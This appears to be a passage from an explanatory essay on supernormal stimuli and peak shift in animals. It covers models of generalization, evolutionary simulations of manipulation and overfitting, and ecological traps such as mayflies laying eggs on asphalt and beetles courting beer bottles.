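A pigeon trained to peck at a vertical line pecks less the further the line tilts. The model doesn't predict this gradual decline, because every tilted line overlaps with the vertical one in the same small region of receptors near the centre. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest adding a stage at which cells pool signals from neighbouring receptors, as cells in real visual systems do. They acknowledge the danger that a theorist can add whatever features would give the right answer.

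The simple formula also fails when an animal must respond to a light alone or a tone alone, but not to both together or to neither. If each raises the score, both together raise it further. An earlier stage that detects the combination could solve this too.

The model also doesn't account for the order of training. If an animal first learns that a light signals food, and then receives food after the light and a tone together, it later responds less to the tone than an animal trained only with the pair. Psychologists call this blocking. The model describes only how the animal behaves after training, not how it learns, so it would predict the same effect if the light-only training came last.

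Ghirlanda and Enquist assume that any process that establishes the same responses to s+ and s− will lead to the same generalization. *Stimulus Control and Performance* describes two exceptions. In the first, animals learn to respond to one stimulus and ignore another whether the two alternate every minute or each appears for an hour a day for several days in a row, but the long blocks produce no peak shift. In the second, Terrace introduced an unrewarded stimulus so briefly and gradually that most pigeons never pecked at it. Those birds discriminated perfectly, but later tests showed no curve of inhibition around the unrewarded stimulus. These exceptions make it risky to apply the model to inherited responses, because there is no record of how those responses evolved.

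### Staddon's argument from one-sided selection

In the laboratory, an experimenter presents a pigeon with the unrewarded stimulus. A newly hatched gull has had no such training, so something in its ancestors' lives must have had the same effect. Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, proposed that animals had to reject things that differed from the natural object in one direction but rarely met things that differed in the other.

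Suppose that a bird's nest is surrounded by pebbles smaller than its eggs, and that birds that brood pebbles raise fewer chicks. Suppose also that nothing larger than an egg ever looks like one. Selection will weaken the response to small objects but not to huge eggs, because no bird ever loses a chick by choosing a huge egg. A bird that prefers larger eggs without limit will do as well as one that prefers eggs of exactly the right size. Over generations, the response to sizes that birds never encounter may even drift.

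A preference skewed toward exaggeration could also be better than an exact one. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* points out that supernormal preferences may evolve when the benefit of choosing something slightly exaggerated outweighs the harm of choosing something too exaggerated. For example, a bird that sometimes misjudges size would make fewer harmful mistakes if it aimed for a size slightly larger than the ideal.

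That paper studied cichlid fish that live in the empty shells of dead snails. The researchers printed replica shells and exaggerated their features up to three standard deviations beyond the population average. The most common preference was open-ended, with the fish favouring the most exaggerated replicas. Such shells are so scarce in nature that the fish can seldom act on this preference. The cichlids offer a simpler test of how a chooser's preferences arise than birds choosing mates, because a male bird's tail can evolve along with females' taste for it, while dead snails cannot evolve shells to suit the fish. However, the replicas were within the range that could plausibly occur, and a true test of supernormality would have to go beyond it.

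Staddon's argument implies that preferences should stay near the natural value when mistakes in both directions were common and harmful. Similarly, according to *When time matters*, a study of human learning, Spence's theory predicts no peak shift when two unrewarded stimuli are equally far from the rewarded one, on opposite sides, because their inhibitory effects should cancel out. Ng and colleagues found no shift in people trained this way.

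The argument's weakness is that it is easy to apply after the fact. Anyone who finds a preference for large eggs can suppose that birds once had to reject small objects. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to list the objects that a species might confuse with its eggs, work out how harmful each mistake would be, and predict the direction of the preference before offering any dummies.

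An earlier review of mating calls found that when females don't prefer the average amount of a call trait, they usually prefer more of it. *Signaling Efficacy Drives the Evolution of Larger Sexual Ornaments by Sexual Selection* lists three other possible explanations for such preferences, none of which requires ancestors to have rejected anything. Choosing exaggerated males may burden females less than choosing males with reduced ornaments, large ornaments may burden males less than reduced ones, or larger ornaments may work better as signals.

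### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Spence's curves and the overlap model describe how an animal extends a response to new things, while Staddon's argument is about the selection that shaped the response. All three could be partly right, but they make different predictions about how far an exaggeration can go and what happens when its direction changes.

Kosaki and Pearce (2015), in *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, tested how far the effect extends. Rats had to escape from a square pool of cloudy water by swimming to one of two platforms just under the surface. Each platform was beside a wall with a black panel, and the other two walls were bare. After ten training sessions, the experimenters removed the platforms, put panels of two different widths on opposite walls, and measured where the rats searched.

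Rats trained with 50 cm panels spent more time near a 100 cm panel than near the familiar width. Rats trained with 100 cm panels divided their time about equally between the two widths. A second experiment, with panels of 25 and 50 cm, gave the same pattern. In a third, rats trained with 25 cm panels were offered a 100 cm panel, four times the familiar width. They spent 29 per cent of their time near the wider panel and 25 per cent near the familiar one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

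Kosaki and Pearce considered three explanations:

- A wide panel might simply provoke a stronger response. But rats trained with wide panels had not searched near them more than other rats searched near narrow ones.
- A wide panel might contain everything in a narrow one plus something extra. That would explain why the rats accepted the wider panel, but not why they preferred it.
- The bare walls, where there was never a platform, might have acted as an unrewarded panel of zero width. Spence's subtraction would then make the response rise and later fall as panels got wider, roughly as the rats' behaviour did.

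Kosaki and Pearce favoured the third explanation, but cautiously, because they had no separate evidence that the rats had learned to avoid bare walls.

The overlap model does not easily explain these results. If a rat always looked from the same spot, the extra width would fall on cells that had been exposed to grey wall in both the rewarded and the unrewarded case. Those cells would have a weight of zero, so the rat should have responded only as strongly to the wider panel as to the familiar one. A real rat sees the panels from many distances, which might reconcile the results with the model, but the effect of size is still less simple than that of brightness. Limits also appeared in the earlier bird experiments, where gull chicks pecked less at very thick rods and adult gulls feared the largest eggs. In those cases, fear or some other response may have interfered with a preference that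 would otherwise have kept rising.

Ghirlanda and Enquist proposed a cleaner test with two white lamps. Animals are rewarded when the first lamp is dim and the second bright, but not when the first is bright and the second dim, so the total brightness is the same in both arrangements. The overlap model predicts that animals will respond even more strongly if the first lamp is dimmer and the second brighter than in training. A general preference for brightness predicts no difference if the total stays the same, and bell curves predict that the response will eventually fall as the difference between the lamps grows.

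One way to distinguish the learning accounts from a fixed preference for larger things would be to switch whether the unrewarded object is smaller or larger than the rewarded one. The learning accounts predict that the direction of the preference will switch too. Huff's rats have already shown this reversal for loudness. An equivalent test for an inherited response would compare two related species, one whose ancestors had to reject smaller objects and one whose ancestors had to reject larger ones. Staddon's argument predicts that the first species will prefer exaggeratedly large objects and the second exaggeratedly small ones.

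Newer studies show that peak shift can be weak. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* reports that bumblebees visited a novel stimulus, which lay beyond the rewarded one on the side away from the unrewarded one, about as often as the rewarded stimulus itself, so the peak had widened rather than moved. *Does quantity matter to a stingless bee?* suggests that peak shift may explain why bees trained to choose one shape over a blank card later chose equally between one shape and four, though four shapes may have been too far from one for a strong shift. *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) also describes the bias as directional but limited. Such a bias could start the evolution of a longer tail or a brighter warning colour, but it could not by itself explain a preference that grows without end.

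Peak shift is harder to interpret in humans because people can reason about the stimuli. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* notes that people can respond to a relation between stimuli, such as "the greener one", as well as to physical similarity, and that peak shift emerges when circumstances make it hard to use a rule. *When time matters* describes how a peak shift can also appear in a group's average when some people follow a relational rule and others choose whatever most resembles the rewarded stimulus. A human preference for an exaggerated object could therefore have a different cause from a pigeon's, even if the two curves look alike.

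Longer experience can also remove these biases. In 1975 Blough rewarded pigeons for pecking at wavelengths from 597 to 617 nm but not at shorter ones. After many days the birds still pecked most at colours just inside the rewarded range and least at those just outside it. *Stimulus Control and Performance* reports that both the peak and the dip disappeared with further training. Blough's pigeons repeatedly saw the whole range, but a gull never encounters giant eggs, so its bias has no chance to wear off in this way.

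## What does selection do about things an animal never meets?

As Staddon argued, a preference for giant eggs does a bird no harm if it never meets one. The same is true of any response that nothing triggers. A mutation that changes such a response is neutral (it has no effect on fitness), so its frequency changes only through genetic drift, the chance differences in who leaves offspring. Selection therefore can't correct an untriggered response that would be harmful or preserve one that would be useful.

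Strictly, this applies only to a mutation that changes the response to giant eggs and nothing else. If the same genes also affect the response to ordinary eggs, selection on that response will change both. The effect of selection therefore depends largely on whether an animal's responses can evolve separately.

### Too many stimuli to store

*Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution* (Enquist, Arak and colleagues, 2002) explains why no real animal inherits a separate response to every possible stimulus. An animal with just 1,000 receptors, each either on or off, could experience 2^1000 patterns of stimulation, a number with 302 digits. Each pattern would need its own stored response, but estimates of the human brain's storage capacity run from only 2^33 to 2^52 bits (about 9 billion to 4.5 quadrillion), and a genome can store even less.

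A smaller table would still be hard to fill in. Evolution works by trial and error, and even a modest number of entries can combine in too many ways for a population to try them all. Entries for stimuli that never occurred would be arbitrary.

Real nervous systems have far fewer adjustable parts, and each part affects the response to many stimuli, so an animal's response to something new is a by-product of its responses to familiar things, as in the overlap model. Responding this way usually helps, because similar things often have similar effects, but it is imprecise. An animal that lives on berries usually can't tell whether a new kind is poisonous, and it may even prefer the new berry to those it already eats.

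### The Game of Presence

Enquist and colleagues used a simple model, the Game of Presence, to show what can happen when another organism benefits from these untested responses. An actor is either present or absent, and a reactor chooses how much effort, x, to make in response. The actor might be a male bird in a territory, and the reactor a female deciding how much to invest in breeding. When the actor is present, it receives x and the reactor receives x − x².

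| Effort (x) | Actor's payoff | Reactor's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The reactor's payoff changes at a rate of 1 − 2x as its effort, x, increases, so it peaks at x = 0.5. The actor always gains from more effort by the reactor, so their interests conflict above 0.5. If the reactor simply knows that the actor is there, the game has a stable solution at 0.5, because reactors that make more or less effort leave fewer offspring and selection returns the population to that level.

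In a more realistic version, the reactor has to recognise the actor by its appearance, which can change by mutation. The simulations had 100 actors and 100 reactors. Each actor had one appearance from a fixed list, and each reactor had a separate response, between 0 and 1, to every appearance. In each generation every actor met every reactor, and individuals with higher payoffs were more likely to leave offspring. One per cent of the offspring were mutants. A mutant actor got a random appearance, and a mutant reactor got a random new value for one of its responses. At the start, all the actors looked the same and all the reactors responded to every appearance with the ideal effort of 0.5.

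This starting point was stable only when the list had a single appearance. With two or more, the reactors' average effort fluctuated and usually rose above 0.5, and the more appearances there were, the higher it rose. This happened because nothing kept the responses to unused appearances at 0.5, so they drifted, and some became much stronger. When a mutant actor had one of these appearances, it drew extra effort from the reactors and its descendants spread. Selection then weakened the reactors' response to that appearance, but meanwhile their responses to others had drifted. The most common appearance kept changing throughout the 15,000 generations of each run.

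A longer list of appearances makes the reactors more vulnerable because the strongest response to an unused appearance is likely to be higher. Suppose that drift has completely scrambled the responses to k unused appearances, so that each is a random number between 0 and 1. The highest will then average k/(k + 1), which is 0.5 for one unused appearance, 0.75 for three and 0.9 for nine. The actors don't always find the most effective appearance, because they also depend on chance mutations. When Enquist and colleagues attached a penalty of 0.1 to half the appearances, actors still used those appearances to a considerable extent, although they manipulated the reactors somewhat less.

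This kind of manipulation requires that new appearances can arise, that the reactor responds after observing the actor, and that their interests differ. A plaster egg or a pebble has no interests and leaves no offspring, so only the first half of the process applies. The animal's response to the object drifts harmlessly until the object happens to appear, and selection can begin to correct the response only if the object becomes common enough to affect reproduction.

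### Reactors that generalize

The reactors in this simulation used a response table whose entries could drift independently, which real animals can't have. Untested responses may therefore become more arbitrary in the model than in real animals, so Enquist and colleagues repeated the game with a small artificial neural network, which generalizes, as the reactor.

Actors still manipulated the networks into making more than the ideal effort, but less than the tables had made. The networks tended not to give the same response to very different stimuli, and their output was difficult to push far from the ideal. Tying responses together thus partly protected the reactors from manipulation.

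After 150,000 generations, the experimenters split the simulation in two. In one branch only the actors went on evolving, and they became better at manipulation. (In a 1996 experiment by William Rice, male fruit flies evolved while females could not, and the males likewise gained in ways that harmed the females.) In the other branch the actors' appearances stopped changing while the reactors went on evolving, and the reactors reached the ideal effort. Their earlier excess effort therefore did not come from an inability to represent the right response.

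In further simulations, Enquist and colleagues varied the number of receptors in the network's artificial retina and found that reactors with more receptors were, on average, easier to manipulate. More receptors allow finer discrimination, but they also increase the number of different stimuli that can affect the animal, most of which its ancestors never met.

### Preferences for traits a species lacks

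If animals have responses that selection has never tested, females of some species should prefer male traits that their own males don't have. Many do, but such a preference can arise in two ways. *The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias* distinguishes adaptive sensory biases, which selection favoured because they helped with something else, such as finding food, from hidden preferences, which are neutral by-products of an animal's physiology. Only the hidden preferences are untested, because selection never shaped them.

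The best-known case is the swordtail, a fish whose males have a long extension of the tail fin, the "sword". In 1990, Alexandra Basolo found that females of a closely related platyfish also preferred males with swords, although their own males had none and the females were unlikely to have seen a sworded male in nature. The finding was controversial, but Ord (2026), in *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation*, reports that later analyses still support the view that the preference is older than the sword. Ord also describes evidence that the females prefer larger mates in general, and that a sword makes a male look larger. Female mollies, whose males also lack swords, preferred videos of males with digitally added swords.

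If this explanation is right, the platyfish preference is not purely a by-product. Females do meet males of different sizes, so selection could have acted on their preference for large ones, and the sword would be a new way of triggering that preference.

Michael Ryan and Stanley Rand found a similar result for sound. *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches* (Mizuno and Soma, 2023) summarises their work: females of the túngara frog and related species commonly prefer complex calls, whether or not their own males make them. In 2000 Scott Sakaluk extended the idea to food. Males of some cricket species give their mates an edible gift, which the female eats while sperm passes into her body. Sakaluk offered these gifts to females of three species whose males give nothing, and the females accepted more sperm than they did without a gift. Their response probably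 began as an ordinary appetite for food.

Mizuno and Soma tested whether estrildid finches, a family of small seed-eating birds, have a preference for white dots that might have come from feeding. About a quarter of the species have white dots on their plumage, but their common ancestor probably did not. The experimenters showed 95 birds from 12 species two sheets of paper for an hour, one printed with white dots and the other with white stripes, and counted how often each bird looked at them. Hungry birds directed about 61.5 per cent of their looks at the dots. Birds with food directed 56 per cent, which was not significantly different from an even split. Species with dotted plumage did not differ significantly from those without it.

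Mizuno and Soma suggest the birds are attracted to dots because they search for seeds on the ground. The link with hunger supports this only weakly. The hungry test always came first, so the birds may simply have become used to the patterns by the next day. When the analysis left out three species tested in only one sex, the preference was significant in both conditions. The birds had also eaten round seeds in captivity, so the preference may not be entirely inherited.

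These cases suggest that responses to unfamiliar things are less arbitrary than the table version of the Game of Presence implies. If each response drifted independently, related species should gradually differ in their preferences for traits they lack. But the frogs and finches share such preferences with their relatives, which is more likely if the preferences depend on a sensory system or feeding habit that selection still maintains.

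### When past variation prepares a population for new conditions

Selection may also improve an animal's responses to conditions its ancestors never met. New conditions in nature often combine familiar parts in new ways, and a population that has adapted to the parts may cope with the new combination.

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested this by evolving simulated logic circuits. Each circuit had four binary inputs, x, y, w and z, and one output. Its fitness was the share of the 16 possible input combinations it got right. One goal was (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Some populations kept this goal throughout, while others switched every 20 generations to a goal with a similar structure, such as one with EQ (true when its two inputs match) in place of one XOR.

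When the goal kept changing, the circuits evolved a separate module for each part of the task. Eventually, one or two mutations were usually enough to readapt them to an earlier goal. Populations that had evolved under a fixed goal took about a dozen times as many generations to adapt to a new one.

Parter and colleagues then tested both kinds of population on goals that neither had met. When a goal kept the familiar structure except for one new part, such as an AND in place of an XOR, descendants of the circuits that had evolved under changing conditions won about 70 per cent of direct competitions. When the goal was a random function, each side won about equally often. The results were weaker in a second model, of RNA folding, where past variation helped with new combinations of familiar parts but not significantly with an unfamiliar part.

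Selection maintains an ability to cope with change only while change continues. The flexible circuits usually had more gates than the task required, and when the goal stopped changing, their flexibility declined within a few tens of generations if selection favoured smaller circuits even slightly.

### Overfitting to past conditions

In machine learning, a model overfits when it fits the details of its training examples so closely that it performs worse on new ones. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, looked for the same problem in evolution. They simulated a network of genes that controlled how an organism developed. The target body plans resembled insects and differed in which of four features, such as wings or antennae, they had. The full class contained eight body plans, but selection favoured only three of them, in turn.

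The result depended on how often the target changed:

- When it changed every two generations, the network came to produce a single compromise that matched none of the three targets.
- When it changed every four million generations, the network produced only the first target.
- When it changed every 40,000 generations, the network produced all three targets and, less often, three other members of the class.

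Kouvaris and colleagues then tracked two errors over time at a moderate rate of change. Training error measured how poorly the body plans the network tended to produce matched the three past targets, and test error measured how poorly they matched the whole class. Both errors fell at first. Later, the network showed what they call overfitting. Training error kept falling while test error rose, because the network was becoming specialised in the particular combinations found in the three past targets.

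Two methods that reduce overfitting in machine learning also worked here. Adding random noise to the targets delayed overfitting. Reducing the organism's fitness slightly for each connection between genes eliminated it, and the network then produced all eight body plans, though too large a penalty prevented the network from learning anything. The penalty worked partly because the four features in the test varied independently, so a network with few connections between them was the right one.

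Overfitting is harder to identify in an actual species. Leong, Imaizumi and colleagues (2025), in *Implications From the Analogous Relationship Between Evolutionary and Learning Processes*, suggest ground-nesting birds as an example, because their nests are hidden from predators but occasional floods destroy them. However, if floods are rare enough, nesting on the ground may produce the most chicks in the long run. In that case the birds are accepting a risk rather than overfitting.

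The simulations by Parter and Kouvaris measure what a population can produce or how quickly it adapts after conditions change, whereas the egg experiments test how an animal responds the first time it meets a supernormal stimulus. The simulations also use targets made of features that are either on or off, so a new target is a new combination of features, such as wings and antennae. An egg twice the normal size takes a familiar feature beyond its usual range.

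### Responding well the first time

Two models from 2025 deal more directly with an animal meeting something new. In *Fitness and Overfitness* (Rappeport and Nitzan, 2025), each organism is a rule that turns an environmental cue, such as temperature, into a response. Every generation brings a new random cue, and organisms whose responses are closer to the best one become more common. Some rules have more adjustable parameters than others, and random noise affects which response is best.

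In any one generation, the fittest organism usually had one of the most complex rules. But it tended to do poorly in the next generation, because it had succeeded by fitting its own generation's cue and noise. Over 1,000 generations, the rules that took over were usually about as complex as the environment's rule. Rappeport and Nitzan call the failure of over-complex rules "overfitness". Their model did not penalize complexity, so simple drives could have an advantage even if complex ones took no extra resources to build. But all the cues came from the same range, so the model does not test how organisms respond to a cue outside it.

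*Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity* (Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan, 2025) considers new kinds of conditions. It begins with a simple example of a learner that has to choose which cues to rely on. One cue is weak but present in every habitat, while each of the others is strong in one habitat and absent elsewhere.

| | Familiar habitat 1 | Familiar habitat 2 | New habitat |
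|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the weak, constant cue | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Strength of the cue specific to that habitat | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Score when relying on the constant cue | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Score when relying on the two familiar strong cues | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

The learner scores 3.5 rather than 5 because it has to divide its attention between the two strong cues. Relying on these cues is better in both habitats where the learner has trained, but useless in the new one. Choosing a strategy by its average past performance therefore favours the one that will fail in the new habitat.

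Ferretti and colleagues simulated a population of 128 individuals to see when evolution would favour the other strategy. In each generation, every individual met one of 100 sets of local conditions, chosen at random. Compared with a population that evolved under the average of all these conditions, this one contained more generalists, whose fitness varied less from place to place. Variation in fitness makes the population behave as if it were smaller:

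N_eff ≈ N / (1 + V/f²)

Here N is the actual population size, f is the average fitness and V is the variance in fitness across local conditions. If V equals f², for example, 128 individuals are as subject to chance as 64 would normally be. A population dominated by specialists has a high V, so chance tends to move it away from specialism, whereas a population of generalists is more stable. The effect was clearest in populations of intermediate size, around a hundred in this simulation, so it may be weak in very large populations.

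### Memory without generalization

Other work suggests that populations become prepared more easily for conditions they have met before than for new ones. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) studied self-copying computer programs that gained extra processing time for performing certain tasks. Two environments rewarded different sets of tasks. When the environments alternated about every 30 generations, a typical evolved program had nearly 46,000 variants, one or two mutations away, that were perfectly adapted to the other environment, compared with one such variant for a typical program that evolved in one of the constant environments.

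This advantage disappeared when the experimenters moved the programs to an environment with 127 new tasks. If all the programs had the same mutation rate, those from alternating environments adapted no faster than the others. When the mutation rate could itself evolve, some changing environments favoured a higher rate, and programs with that rate acquired more of the new tasks. The higher rate helped because it produced more variants for selection to act on, not because the programs were already adapted to those tasks.

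Bacteria have evolved a comparable memory in the laboratory. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a 2025 experiment in which Barnett and colleagues repeatedly forced populations of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch between two states. One lineage evolved a short, repeated DNA sequence that mutated very easily and worked as a reversible switch. This sequence prepared the bacteria for a change their ancestors had already made many times.

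Results from one pair of environments may not apply to another. *The variability of evolvability* (Petak, Frati and colleagues, 2025) simulated populations evolving under 105 different pairs of alternating targets. Alternation helped populations reach a higher maximum fitness with some pairs and prevented it with others. Sometimes a population that had adapted to one target was worse placed to reach the other than a random starting population.

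## What happens to wild animals in surroundings changed by people?

An ecological trap is harder to demonstrate than a preference for a dummy egg. Robertson and Hutto set three tests. First, the animals must prefer the suspected trap to another habitat or like both equally. Second, survival or breeding success must differ between the two habitats. Third, the animals must do worse in the habitat they choose than in another that was open to them. A bird that breeds badly in a wheat field because rivals hold every meadow is short of habitat rather than trapped.

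Preference is the hardest of these to establish. A high density of nests doesn't prove it, because dominant birds may have driven the others out of better habitat. Robertson and Hutto recommend looking at which sites returning migrants fill first, where dominant animals settle, which territories their owners keep from year to year, and where numbers stay steady. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that let animals choose.

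Ecological traps involve choices of habitat. Biologists use the wider term "evolutionary trap" for any decision in which a once reliable cue misleads an animal, including whom to mate with or which way to crawl.

### Mayflies on asphalt

Mayflies grow up in water and have only a short time as winged adults to mate and lay their eggs. They find water by the light it reflects. Light from the sky becomes horizontally polarised when it reflects off water, meaning that its waves vibrate mainly parallel to the surface. Few other things in nature reflect light in this way, so an insect that flew towards such light would usually reach water. Exceptions included the tar pits at Rancho La Brea in Los Angeles, which trapped water insects during the last ice age.

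Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, studied six mayfly species at a mountain creek near Budapest, where a road runs a few metres from the water. Females laid their eggs on the darkest, smoothest patches of asphalt, flying over them and turning back at the edges. One female's packet holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, none of which can survive on a road.

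To find the cue, the researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted the mayflies landing on a small square of each for 30 seconds at a time. In 14 counts on one May evening, one species made 530 landings on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil, so brightness alone did not attract them. Darkness alone did not either, since matt black cloth was about as dark as the plastic but attracted almost none. The sheets did not differ in temperature. The swarm followed the black plastic when the researchers carried it slowly along, keeping it level, but ignored it when they held it upright, so that its reflections were no longer horizontally polarised.

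| Surface | Brightness (foil = 100) | Degree of polarisation | Mayflies' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23 | 55% | Dense swarms and egg-laying |
| Dry asphalt | 26 | 31% | Swarms and egg-laying, mainly on dark, smooth patches |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 18 | 15% | A few landings |
| Matt black cloth | 24 | 9% | Almost none |
| Shiny white plastic | 98 | 8% | Almost none |
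| Aluminium foil | 100 | 3% | Almost none |

A road can polarise light more strongly than a stream because asphalt absorbs the light that enters it. In a stream, some light passes through the surface and comes back out vertically polarised, which weakens the horizontal polarisation of the reflected light. Ripples also scatter the direction of polarisation, and trees often shade the water. Video measurements at the creek showed patchy polarisation from the water and much more even polarisation from the road.

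Forgan, Cohen Suárez and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the visual cues of an evolutionary trap for aquatic insects*, put the usual range for natural water at roughly 30 to 80 per cent polarisation, compared with 95 to 100 per cent for some artificial surfaces. The dry road's 31 per cent is at the bottom of the natural range. The figures are not strictly comparable because polarisation depends on the viewing angle, but a road could plausibly polarise light more strongly than a small, rippled creek, though not more strongly than a calm lake. Forgan and colleagues also suggest that insects might prefer the strongest signal available because it can indicate water that is deeper, calmer or darker at the bottom. If hardly anything polarised light more strongly than good water, the one-sided selection Staddon described would have set no upper limit on this preference.

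Glossy black surfaces are therefore an exaggerated cue. A dull road that only matches the nearby creek is closer to an ordinary cue that no longer leads to successful reproduction, since the female lays her eggs there as she would over water, but they die.

Kriska and colleagues did not count dead eggs, but their claim that the eggs die is reasonable because the eggs need water. More importantly, they did not offer mayflies a direct choice between road and creek or estimate what share of females laid on the road. The road also had open sky above it and warmer air, which kept the swarms active about 15 minutes longer. Robertson and Hutto nevertheless count this study among the strongest demonstrations of a trap. They pair it with experiments by Horváth and colleagues in which dragonflies preferred pools of crude oil to suitable water nearby and died in the oil.

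### A bridge over the Danube

Szaz, Horvath and colleagues (2015), in *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo*, observed mass swarms of the mayfly on 23 nights over two summers at a lamp-lit bridge in Tahitótfalu, northern Hungary. Females fly upstream before laying, which compensates for the downstream drift of their eggs and young. At the bridge, many flew up to the lamps and then came down to lay on the asphalt. They died soon afterwards, leaving a layer of bodies and yellow egg batches several centimetres thick. About 99 per cent of the dead were female.

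In a separate test above the river, a polarised light attracted 5 to 10 times as many mayflies as an unpolarised light of the same intensity. On the bridge, however, mayflies also responded to at least one other cue. The bodies formed a white layer that almost eliminated the polarised reflection from the asphalt, yet females kept landing on it, and the layer was thickest directly under the lamps.

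The females could clearly have laid in the river, because they had been flying just above it. A female that laid on the bridge lost all the offspring those eggs could have produced. But Szaz and colleagues did not estimate how many females laid in the river instead, so the loss to the population is unknown.

Glass can attract water insects too, and the best-known case involves caddis flies. *Glass buildings on river banks as “polarized light traps”* reports that they swarmed at vertical panes and proposes that the buildings' dark outlines and polarised reflections attracted them, perhaps helped by indoor lights after sunset. The swarming was unexpected because an upright pane does not resemble a river's surface, and Kriska's mayflies had ignored upright plastic. Different water insects evidently use polarised light as a cue in somewhat different ways.

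### Beetles on bottles

In September 1981 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw two male jewel beetles trying to mate with a beer bottle at Dongara in Western Australia. According to Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*, they found two more males on other bottles. Males of this species fly a metre or two above the ground in search of females, which are large, glossy, golden-brown and unable to fly. A brown beer bottle is also glossy, and much larger than a female. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize WINNER* reports that wine bottles attracted no beetles.

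The bottle looks like an exaggerated cue, but the evidence is weaker than the story's fame suggests. A male on a bottle shows that the bottle can trigger mating behaviour, but researchers would have to offer males a choice between a bottle and a live female to show that the bottle triggers it more strongly. Either way, mating with a bottle produces no young.

The fitness loss is an assumption. Gwynne and Rentz saw ants attacking one male beetle on a bottle and found another male dead, and they suggested that bottles might interfere with the species' mating system. Scientific American noted that nobody had studied the effect on the beetle population. That effect could be small even if individual males lose a great deal of fitness, because other males may fertilise the same females.

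### Turtles and artificial light

Sea turtles hatch on beaches at night and normally find the sea by the light of the open horizon. Robertson and Hutto, citing Witherington (1997), describe how lights on beachfront buildings can lead hatchlings inland, where they are unlikely to survive. If the hatchlings crawl towards the lamps even though the horizon is still there, the lamps are acting as an exaggerated cue.

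The sea is the better option and is only a short crawl away. Robertson and Hutto use the case as an illustration, however, and do not report how many hatchlings go the wrong way or how many of those die. Measuring the fitness loss would require comparing the share of hatchlings that reach the water alive on lit and unlit stretches of the same beach. Even then, most of the losses might occur on a few brightly lit beaches and have little effect on the species as a whole.

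### How often do suspected traps pass all three tests?

Robertson and Hutto reviewed 45 papers that claimed to have found an ecological trap or had been cited as evidence of one. Only eight contained a reasonable measure of habitat preference, while 18 relied on the density of animals, nests or territories. Most estimated survival or breeding success, but only one estimated both. Five papers met all three of Robertson and Hutto's criteria for demonstrating a trap.

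| Animal | Setting | Evidence of preference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayflies | Asphalt roads | Choice experiment | Eggs die |
| Dragonflies | Crude oil | Choice experiment | Adults die |
| Indigo buntings | Forest clearings with long, winding edges | Older males settle there and return | Fewer young, probably because of nest predators |
| Blackcaps | Plantations of an introduced tree | Arriving birds settle there first | More nests lost to predators |
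| Chestnut-collared longspurs | Fields of an introduced plant | Birds arrive at the same time as in native habitat | More nests lost, and slower-growing chicks |

Robertson and Hutto rate the evidence for the two birds at the bottom as weak because those studies did not use several separate plots of each habitat. The longspurs are also a milder case than the others, since they liked both habitats equally.

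A preference for a setting that looks risky can be harmless. In another of the 45 papers, female goldeneye ducks preferred nest sites near the shore and the forest edge, but the researchers detected no harm from this preference.

Five out of 45 doesn't mean that traps are rare in nature. Many of the studies had other aims, and a study that measures density instead of preference can't settle whether a trap exists. The share also can't be used to estimate how common traps are across species, because it comes from papers that people cite as examples.

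There is even less evidence about effects on whole populations. Battin's *When Good Animals Love Bad Habitats* (2004) described the evidence for ecological traps as largely anecdotal, although theory suggested that under most circumstances a trap would drive a local population to extinction. A 2016 review, *Ecological traps*, found that researchers had mostly studied behaviour in a few neighbouring patches of habitat, even though conservation managers need to know how traps affect whole populations. Ten years later, Forgan and colleagues say it is still unclear how solar panels and other artificial polarisers affect insect populations.

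*Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* (2025) reports that young coral reef fish settled on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, when adults of their species were present. The adults still attract young fish but no longer indicate living coral. The paper describes this only as a potential ecological trap.

### Can populations escape?

Selection removes a harmful preference faster when the trap reduces fitness more. Suppose one female mayfly in a hundred already avoids roads, daughters always behave like their mothers, and roads destroy a share s of the other females' eggs. The ratio of avoiders to non-avoiders then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s) each generation.

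| Share of eggs lost (s) | Generations for avoiders to rise from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 910 |
| 10% | About 87 |
| 50% | About 13 |

The Danube mayfly has one generation a year, so each generation in these figures is one year for that species. Real inheritance is more complicated than this calculation assumes, and a population may contain no avoiders. Still, it shows why a mild trap can last for centuries, while a severe one could disappear within decades if the population survives that long.

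Populations caught in an ecological trap may not survive. *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* (Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a trap became more dangerous as a population shrank, because with fewer rivals a larger share of the animals could settle in the trap, the habitat they preferred. The paper also cites models in which selection against a trap is weaker when good habitat remains nearby than when the good habitat itself has deteriorated but is still attractive.

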